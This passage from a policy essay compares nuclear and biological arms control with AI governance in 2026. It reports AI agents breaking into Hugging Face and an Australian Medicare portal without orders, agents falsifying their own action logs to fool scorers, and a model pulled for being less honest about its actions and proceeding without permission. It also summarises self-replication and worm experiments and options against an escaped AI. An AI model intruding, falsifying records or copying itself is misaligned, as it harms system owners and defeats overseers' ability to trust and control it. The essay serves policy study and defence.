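This is good evidence that states can plan together for failures of command. Neither side had to let in an inspector or admit that its officers were unreliable. But the central case, an accidental nuclear explosion, has never occurred, so nobody knows whether the other side would have believed the message.

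There were actual breaches of the 1963 nuclear test ban. The treaty allowed underground tests only if they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the territory of the state that carried them out, whatever that state had intended. In January 1965 the Soviet Union used a shallow underground nuclear explosion to dig a reservoir in Kazakhstan, and monitors detected debris from it over Japan. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet Union replied that the leak was too small to violate the treaty.

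American tests leaked as well. Engineers expected the Baneberry test, held in Nevada in December 1970, to stay underground, but the explosion broke through the surface and released a large radioactive cloud. The United States stopped testing for about six months and tightened its rules for containing explosions. In 1985 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty through such leaks, but neither country left it.

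Leaks from underground tests are the closest nuclear precedent for inadvertent non-compliance. The governments complained, argued about quantities, improved their engineering and kept the agreement, and they could do the same over AI. OpenAI's engineers had a harder task in July, however, because an AI system can look for ways around repairs.

The third precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Reactor 4 exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On Monday morning radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Moscow made its first public statement that evening. Under the convention, a state must notify affected countries, directly or through the IAEA, of an accident that could send significant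 radioactivity across its borders. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and follow up with information that helps others protect themselves.

The convention covers a state's own facilities and those of companies and individuals under its jurisdiction or control, so it avoids the problem of attribution. Australia would have needed to show only that OpenAI's agent belonged to a company under American jurisdiction, not that the United States was responsible for the agent. An AI agreement could adopt this wording almost unchanged.

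### The American-Chinese channel

The United States and China have been trying since 2024 to set up something similar for AI. Their first talks, in Switzerland that year, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.

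When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they agreed on one point, which the Los Angeles Times describes as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In the White House's narrower account, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under that wording, AI could still analyse warning data or recommend a response, provided a person decided. The agreement was a statement with no means of verification, and it concerned what governments would deliberately delegate to AI.

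The Trump administration took little interest in such talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American and Chinese officials. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, the White House announced a communication channel for serious AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November. The announcement left open when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it and what each side would disclose, as the Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI.

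Shortly before the summit, China and the US held a first dialogue on AI, which China's commerce ministry described as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That arrangement gives the dialogue regular meetings and senior officials, but it also puts AI alongside tariffs and chip sales, the subject that crowded out safety in 2024.

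In a speech in November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

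The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the exchange due by that month, but there is no clear confirmation that it took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Even a written version of the agreement Bessent described would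 not have applied to a civilian agent researching health spending.

Unlike the 1971 agreement, the channel has no defined trigger, no promise by each side to improve its own safeguards and, so far, no working procedure. But the two governments began before any AI disaster had happened, while the 1986 notification convention came only after Chernobyl.

The US and China will find it difficult to agree on what should trigger the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at a portal like Australia's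 would each meet Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's.

A low threshold could overwhelm the officials with minor reports, and a rival would learn something from each one about how an unreleased model behaves. With a high threshold, officials might use the channel for the first time to report a catastrophe. A middle course would be to report every intrusion into a government system or essential service, whether or not it did damage. That would have covered the Medicare portal intrusion, which did not look serious until somebody checked what the agent had taken.

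### When the owner does not notice

Triolo also told VOA that both governments would first need laws requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such laws, the officials on the channel might know less than the company's engineers. But a company can only report what it has noticed, and in 2026 the longest delay was often between the incident and the company noticing it.

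| Incident | Who raised the alarm | Time until the operator knew its agents were responsible | Further time until it told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the compromise | Same day |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | About 54 days | About 30 days |
| British tests | AISI's security monitoring | Up to 3 days | Before AISI published its account |

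In the Medicare case, the prime minister's office heard of the intrusion about 93 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about it for the first 54 days, then knew for 30 days without telling Services Australia. The news took another nine days to pass through the Australian government. A law requiring immediate reporting and a perfectly staffed channel to carry the report would together have saved at most 39 days.

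The nuclear agreements could largely rely on accidents being noticed. The staff at Chernobyl knew that night that something terrible had happened, but the world was slow to hear because the Soviet government kept quiet. Sweden found out anyway when fallout carried by the wind set off radiation alarms there. By contrast, an intrusion by an AI agent may leave only a few unusual lines in a server's logs.

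To shorten the first delay, operators have to watch their agents as they work. AISI found that its general security tools had caught the problem only afterward, and it is building monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. OpenAI plans to extend its monitoring of the reasoning models write down before they act. Both measures are sensible, and an agreement could require them.

Monitoring depends on accurate records, though. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions. About 7% of the logs they evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small-scale. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than human investigators, but an investigator who relied on those logs would also have been misled.

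A victim can sometimes detect an incident that the AI's owner has missed. The 1971 agreement required each side to report unexplained signals, and an AI channel could similarly let a government that has found an intruder ask whether the other country's companies recognise it. Those companies would then have to search their records and answer within a fixed time. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, neither company knew that the other was involved in the same incident. Three days later they compared evidence, and Hugging Face reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. A routine question could have revealed this sooner. It would not have helped Services Australia, which seems not to have known that anyone had been in its portal until OpenAI wrote to it.

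## Escape from possession: pathogens, worms and self-copying AI

In each of the 2026 incidents, the operator could end the problem by stopping its own machines, because the agents ran nowhere else. That would not have worked if the agents had moved to computers the operator did not control.

A dangerous technology can leave its holder's possession through theft, release or self-copying. Theft creates a new holder, whom police can look for. In a release, the holder lets the technology out, on purpose or by accident, as when a developer publishes a model's weights or a laboratory leaks a germ. Germs and computer worms can also spread by copying themselves, and need no new owner. Governments have developed a good response to the theft of nuclear material, but they have less experience with releases and very little with weapons that spread by themselves.

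### Theft of nuclear material

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were left in four countries: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Guards went unpaid, and some stores of uranium and plutonium were protected by little more than a padlock. The US Congress responded with the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had proposed. The programme helped the four countries move warheads, destroy missiles and build secure stores, and it paid weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would be less tempted to sell what they knew. By the end of 1996 all the warheads were in Russia, and over two decades the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600.

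In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about twenty bombs by the IAEA's measure, from a metal plant in Kazakhstan to Tennessee. After that, nobody could steal that uranium from the plant. The operation needed a government that knew where the uranium was and wanted to get rid of it.

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 relies on states to restrain smugglers and others who operate in their territory but have signed no treaty. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, admitted passing the technology to other countries. Two months later the Security Council adopted the resolution under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member. The resolution bars states from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to make it a crime for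 such actors to acquire these weapons, and to guard, account for and control the export of related materials.

Both measures benefit because stolen nuclear material is finite and inert. When Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a car in Prague in December 1994, the smugglers no longer had that material, and it had done nothing in the meantime. Stealing a model's weights means copying them, so the theft leaves no gap in the material balance, and seizing one copy doesn't remove the others. An agent running on a stolen copy can also do harm while the police are looking for it.

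A version of Resolution 1540 for AI could still require every government to outlaw the theft of model weights and make developers protect them. It would do less about an agent that escaped on its own. The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity" acting without a state's lawful authority. A lawyer might argue that an escaped agent is an entity, but criminal law works by threatening punishment, and it is unclear what punishment would mean for an agent. The duties to guard and account for the weights would be more useful, because they apply before an agent escapes.

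### Why Nixon renounced biological weapons

Biological weapons are the closest arms control precedent for self-copying AI, because a government that uses one may be unable to limit its effects. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up and confine its research to defence. He said biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

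The armed forces had practical reasons to agree. Documents in the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for an immediate review of the weapons. The resulting study of November 1969, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, noted that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles and that its effects were hard to confine to the target. Commanders generally did not consider such agents useful when they needed quick results, because infections take time to develop.

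The lack of control over germs was therefore a military defect as well as a danger. Nixon renounced biological weapons before any treaty required it, but he kept chemical weapons for retaliation. Chemical weapons also kill cruelly, but they do not multiply. The United States gave up little by renouncing germs because it also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared historical attempts to limit weapons and concluded that whether states want limits depends most on a weapon's military value. Most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example that states have largely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, although nuclear weapons are far more horrible.

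Unlike a germ, an AI agent that occasionally breaks into the wrong computer may still be very valuable to a government or a company, because it does useful work the rest of the time. The United States also had nuclear weapons as a substitute for germs, while governments have no substitute for advanced AI. Losses of control would have to be much more frequent or more frightening to have the same effect on AI policy.

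### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It provides for no inspections, but a state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

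The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it employed about 30,000 people at its height. Its scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons. Alibek also said that planners intended the contagious diseases for targets such as American cities, where an epidemic would start far from the Soviet Union.

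American and Soviet leaders knew that an epidemic could get out of control. This risk helped persuade the United States to give up biological weapons, from which it expected little, but it did not stop the Soviet Union. Soviet planners thought distance would protect them, and officials had no inspectors to fear. A government might feel similarly protected from self-copying AI if it believed its own networks were better defended than its rival's.

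On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip up to four kilometres downwind, and that animals had died as far as 50 kilometres away. They estimated that less than a gram of spores might have caused these deaths.

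The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the plant and asked for an explanation, but the dispute lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility. The leak was an accident, but the government could not explain it honestly without admitting to a forbidden programme.

An agreement that banned certain AI systems would create the same problem. If a government's forbidden system escaped, other countries would need a warning quickly, but warning them would mean admitting that it had broken the agreement. The agreement could promise lenient treatment to a government that reported an escape at once, but the government would have to trust that promise in the middle of a crisis.

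Anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended by itself. Smallpox does spread between people, and in 1971 it infected ten people in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea, and killed three of them. Decades later, the Soviet general Pyotr Burgasov said the source was a weapons test on an island in that sea. The authorities contained the outbreak by closing off the city and vaccinating nearly 50,000 people. They could do this because smallpox has obvious symptoms and an effective vaccine already existed.

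In 1977 an influenza strain that had been absent for about twenty years reappeared and spread around the world. It was so similar to strains from around 1950 that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory freezer or a vaccine trial. Nobody has established which laboratory or country was responsible. By the time scientists recognised the strain, it was already spreading between people, and whoever had held it could no longer recall it.

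### NotPetya

Computer worms spread from machine to machine in a similar way. On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence officers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to plant a worm called NotPetya, which made the files on a computer permanently unreadable. They were targeting Ukraine, but the worm spread abroad through the networks of international companies with offices there. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The worm also spread back to Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion.

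NotPetya also contained an attack tool that someone had stolen from the US National Security Agency and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published that April. The agency still had its own copy. Microsoft had released a patch in March for the flaw the tool exploited, but many companies had not installed it.

The Russian officers controlled the launch of the NotPetya worm but lost containment immediately afterwards. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, almost eight months after the launch. The case was legally simple because the officers were an organ of the Russian state.

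NotPetya's code did not change as it spread, so a company that closed the few routes it used was safe from it. A worm that carried a capable AI model could look for other routes. In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes a prototype by researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. The prototype used AI models to break into computers, then ran the models on the graphics processors of the machines it had infected. Clark calls such viruses self-sustaining.

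### Tests of self-copying

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 tests of skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a customer identity check and buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI thought the models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests were simplified, and a real escape would require completing several steps in a row undetected. The models did best at the early steps, getting money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI had found no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously.

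The tests are also better at ruling out an ability than at proving it. A model that fails the component tasks probably can't copy itself, but the UK AI Security Institute does not claim that passing them all shows a model can. If an escape took four steps and each had a 60% chance of success, an attempt would succeed about 13% of the time. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 75%, assuming that the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the failures. A good security team would react, so detecting failed attempts matters at least as much as the success rate.

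*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter standard by also requiring a copy to persist and work in different computing environments. The study found significant obstacles, including models losing track of what they had been doing.

Results from 2026 are higher. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade tested the whole sequence, from breaking into a computer to starting a working copy there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate rose from about 5% for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6. These models had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen, an open model. The results therefore measure how well they could set up a model on someone else's computer, but not whether they could steal weights from a guarded server.

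Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". The researchers had deliberately planted the weaknesses in them, and a company with even moderate monitoring would be harder to attack. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would attract attention.

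In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments with smaller models, which are easier to move. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company placed an AI worm on one of eight simulated devices and told it to spread. With GLM-5.2, a fairly large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic estimated that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

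The experiments are also relevant to the memory problem that Raizada and colleagues found. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. Anthropic launched the agents with its own software and instructed them to spread, and the target devices did not require a password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise describes simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic also competes with companies that publish their weights, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open models. But many cheap household devices do have poor security, and the objections give more reason to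 doubt the date of Anthropic's forecast than the direction of progress.

None of these experiments measures whether a model would try to spread without instructions. In the July incidents, agents broke into computers without orders but did not copy themselves onto them. There is no well-documented case of an agent doing both outside a laboratory.

### How many chips an escaped system needs

Supporters of chip controls can reply that an escaped system still needs chips, which governments can count.

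Running a large model takes few chips, however. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored as one byte. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes in total. That is enough to hold the model and leave 128 gigabytes for the text it is working on. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the weights in a little over two hours.

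President Biden's 2023 order on AI also required companies to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. An H200 can perform about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, so a cluster would need roughly 50,000 of them to reach that threshold. Nolan writes that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. The table compares a model of that size with two smaller ones.

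| Parameters | Memory needed at one byte each | Hardware with enough memory | Share of the 2023 reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion | 26 GB | 15 television boxes with 4 GB each | Negligible |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | One server with 8 H200s | About 0.02% |
| 5 trillion | 5,000 GB | Five servers with 8 H200s each | About 0.08% |

In another experiment, Anthropic split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 between 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. The model ran slowly, but on hardware that no register of AI chips would include.

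In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a lower threshold for monitoring, which would cover clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. One server with eight H200s would still fall below that limit, though five linked servers would exceed it. Even if a register listed the server, it would not show that an escaped agent had rented it.

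Chip controls could limit how fast an escaped system grew, but they would do little to stop it from surviving. One server can run only a limited number of agents at a time, and training a more capable successor would probably take thousands of chips for months. The system would have to pay for or break into each additional server, giving someone another chance to notice it.

For now, the most capable models are also the hardest to hide, because they need expensive servers, whose owners tend to watch them. Models that fit on television boxes are much weaker. This protection shrinks as small models improve. In 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months, so a skill that only a few companies' systems have today could soon be available in a file anyone can download.

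### What a government could do after an escape

A government could cut the power to the copies it knew about, but finding every copy would be harder. Anthropic expects a worm built on small models to spread more slowly than a typical worm, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days.

Suppose the number of devices infected by a worm doubled every three days. In 54 days, about as long as OpenAI took to notice the Medicare intrusion, one infected device would become about 260,000. Defenders would have to clean about a fifth of the infected devices every day to keep the number level. If they cleaned 99% of a million infected devices and then stopped, the remaining 10,000 would grow back to a million in about 20 days. A real worm would slow down as it ran out of vulnerable devices, so these figures describe only the early stage.

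*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a much worse case, in which an AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent threat to humanity or to the continuity of the US government. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice, and examines three options.

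The most drastic option would be to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment inside buildings would survive. The pulse might do more harm to the people fighting the AI than to the AI itself. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate.

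Another option is to shut down the internet. The US government could try to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. Most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Stopping traffic by withdrawing the routes between networks would require control of major network companies, most of them probably outside the United States. Physically cutting the connections would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and private and satellite links. Any of these measures would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services, and would leave existing copies of the AI intact.

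The last option is to release other software against the AI. One kind would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and another would find and delete copies of the AI. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are speculative. A program that hunts the AI might need as much independence as the AI itself, and its makers could lose control of it too.

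Vermeer concludes that none of the options is reliable, that prevention is therefore paramount, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. His scenario is extreme, and he leaves out local measures that would be more useful against a smaller escape. For the scenario he considers, the conclusion is well supported, because each option fails for a different reason. It is also a problem for any strategy that relies on one powerful country acting alone, since the networks and machines that would have to be shut down are spread across many other countries.

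### Whom a treaty could bind

After an escape, a treaty could still place duties on governments, though not on the escaped system itself. The state where the system was built could require its developer to tell others how to recognise the copies. States where copies were running could order the owners of the machines to disconnect those machines. Governments might be tempted to keep a copy for their own use if the system was more capable than anything they had, so each could promise not to.

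Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention creates a duty of roughly this sort. Members must help a state that asks for assistance if the Security Council decides that a violation of the convention has put it in danger. No state has ever invoked the article, and it is poorly suited to an emergency of unknown origin because a violation must be established first.

Governments would want to know the origin anyway. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants identified correct attribution as a key need in shaping the international response. A government will prepare to retaliate if it believes a rival launched the attack, but it can ask that rival for help if it believes nobody did.

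States have mistaken accidents for deliberate acts before. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Germany and Britain at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler ordered the Blitz, ending the restraint. An AI worm that crossed a border could also be mistaken for a deliberate attack, and it would keep spreading while the two governments argued.

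The number of governments involved would make cooperation harder still. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit missiles by themselves because they owned nearly all of them. A self-copying system could survive in any country with suitable computers and a government that was unwilling or unable to search them. Resolution 1540 may be a better model for this stage than a treaty between two powers, since it binds every UN member and places duties on the state where the danger is found, whoever created it. But many states lack the money and expertise to carry out those duties. The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme supplied both, but took years to do so.

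## Proposals that do not take control for granted

Governments would have few good options after an escape, so some proposals would let a developer build a system, train it further or deploy it only after someone has shown that people can control it. Under drug regulation, a company must already show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Under the NPT, by contrast, a member without nuclear weapons may run reactors and enrichment plants under inspection, and it faces consequences only if inspectors find a problem.

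### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues) and strong public support. The statement did not explain how governments would enforce the ban. A month later, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that did. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping.

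The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. It sorts new training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. This is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24, would have broken the rule.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data for review beforehand and use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each approve the run in writing.
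- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

Owners would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Governments would update the register of the chips in these clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This presumption, like the 1946 proposal to treat any national plant of a dangerous kind as a violation, means inspectors don't have to judge intentions. With AI, they also don't have to judge whether the finished system would obey.

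Limits on chips alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep undeclared, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After three years of such progress, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10^22, and the same sixteen chips could train it in 27 days. The draft therefore bans research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, along with the design of better AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who had worked in the banned fields, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of.

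The conditions for lifting the ban are still open to negotiation. They might include several years of proven success in making AI systems do what people intend, and a single internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. In effect, scientists would have to convince the US and Chinese governments. If they failed, the ban would continue, because the agreement has no end date.

The draft is weakest on systems that already exist. It lets people keep running them because, in August 2025, they did not seem capable enough to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must also control its use, which takes more invasive measures. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no catastrophe, but they were already trained, so a ban on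 further training would have left them running.

### Red lines for behaviour

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, approached the problem from the system's side. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants, among them Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
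- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm;
- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Only the third line is mainly about people misusing AI. The scientists would require developers to show convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that they could stop a dangerous model from being distributed or used. A country whose rules fell short of an international standard could lose access to global markets.

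Some of the red lines forbid an ability and others forbid an action, and these need different evidence. A laboratory can tell a model to copy itself and see whether it succeeds. Palisade's tests came close to this, but their models copied a different model. It is much harder to show that a system will never seek power on its own, because ordering it to seek power doesn't show what it would do without the order. The red lines are also only a recommendation by scientists, and no treaty contains them.

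### Safety cases and outside evaluators

In dangerous industries, engineers' standard form for this kind of proof is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). For instance, someone might claim that an agent cannot reach the internet, and support this by describing the barriers and the results of attempts to get through them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

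OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applied the idea to training itself. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which they reward a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not have.

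卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The training team argues that its methods, sandbox and monitoring together make the run safe. A colleague then looks for flaws in that argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Several senior leaders, including the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alert.

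Some evidence suggests that OpenAI will accept the delays and cancellations such rules can cause. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

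But OpenAI cannot yet show much about command. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During training, the company depends more on containment. The models have no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the sandbox. This is a sensible test, but the model in training may turn out to be more capable than the models that tested the sandbox.

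The other weakness is that OpenAI mostly presents the case to itself. The leaders who can stop a run also want the company to succeed. Auditors and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can check their work, but no government has to approve the run.

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposes three steps, according to the Indian news agency ANI: evaluators from outside organisations would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

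An embedded evaluator has some of the advantages of the American inspectors at Votkinsk and sees far more, but a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. The evaluators would also need an agreed rule about which findings should stop a training run. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a post in which OpenAI proposed part of such a rule. Companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The post left open where the threshold would be and what would count as passing.

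A company that could not pass would have to wait, but nobody could yet force it to. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and Mowshowitz welcomes the plan. He thinks OpenAI's safety cases would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out, but he is not sure they would be enough.

### Agents that follow a treaty

All of these proposals regulate the people who make AI. Another line of research would build the rules into AI agents. Cullen O'Keefe, who proposed Chips for Peace, and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law, even when their owners order them to. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, extends this to international agreements. Governments would agree on a treaty, and their agents would refuse to violate it.

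This would prevent breaches that no government intended, because the agent would decline to commit them. It would also stop an official from using the agent to cheat. Before deploying an agent for work the treaty covered, a government would have to show the other parties that the agent reliably followed the treaty's text and was the same agent they had examined. Otherwise, they would have little reason to let the agent's built-in rules replace ordinary inspections.

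An agent can understand a rule and still break it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Vague treaty language would also be a problem. The NPT does not define "control", so an agent asked whether a joint nuclear exercise was legal would have to settle a question that diplomats have avoided since 1968.

The table shows which kinds of control each proposal addresses and what it takes from nuclear governance.

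| Proposal | Possession | Command | Containment | Nuclear parts it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Yes, through declared chips | Indirectly, by preventing systems that nobody knows how to control | Hardly, for models that already exist | Thresholds, inspectors, inventories, export denial |
| Red lines | Partly, through registration | Yes | Yes, against self-copying | Thresholds, a register, an international audit |
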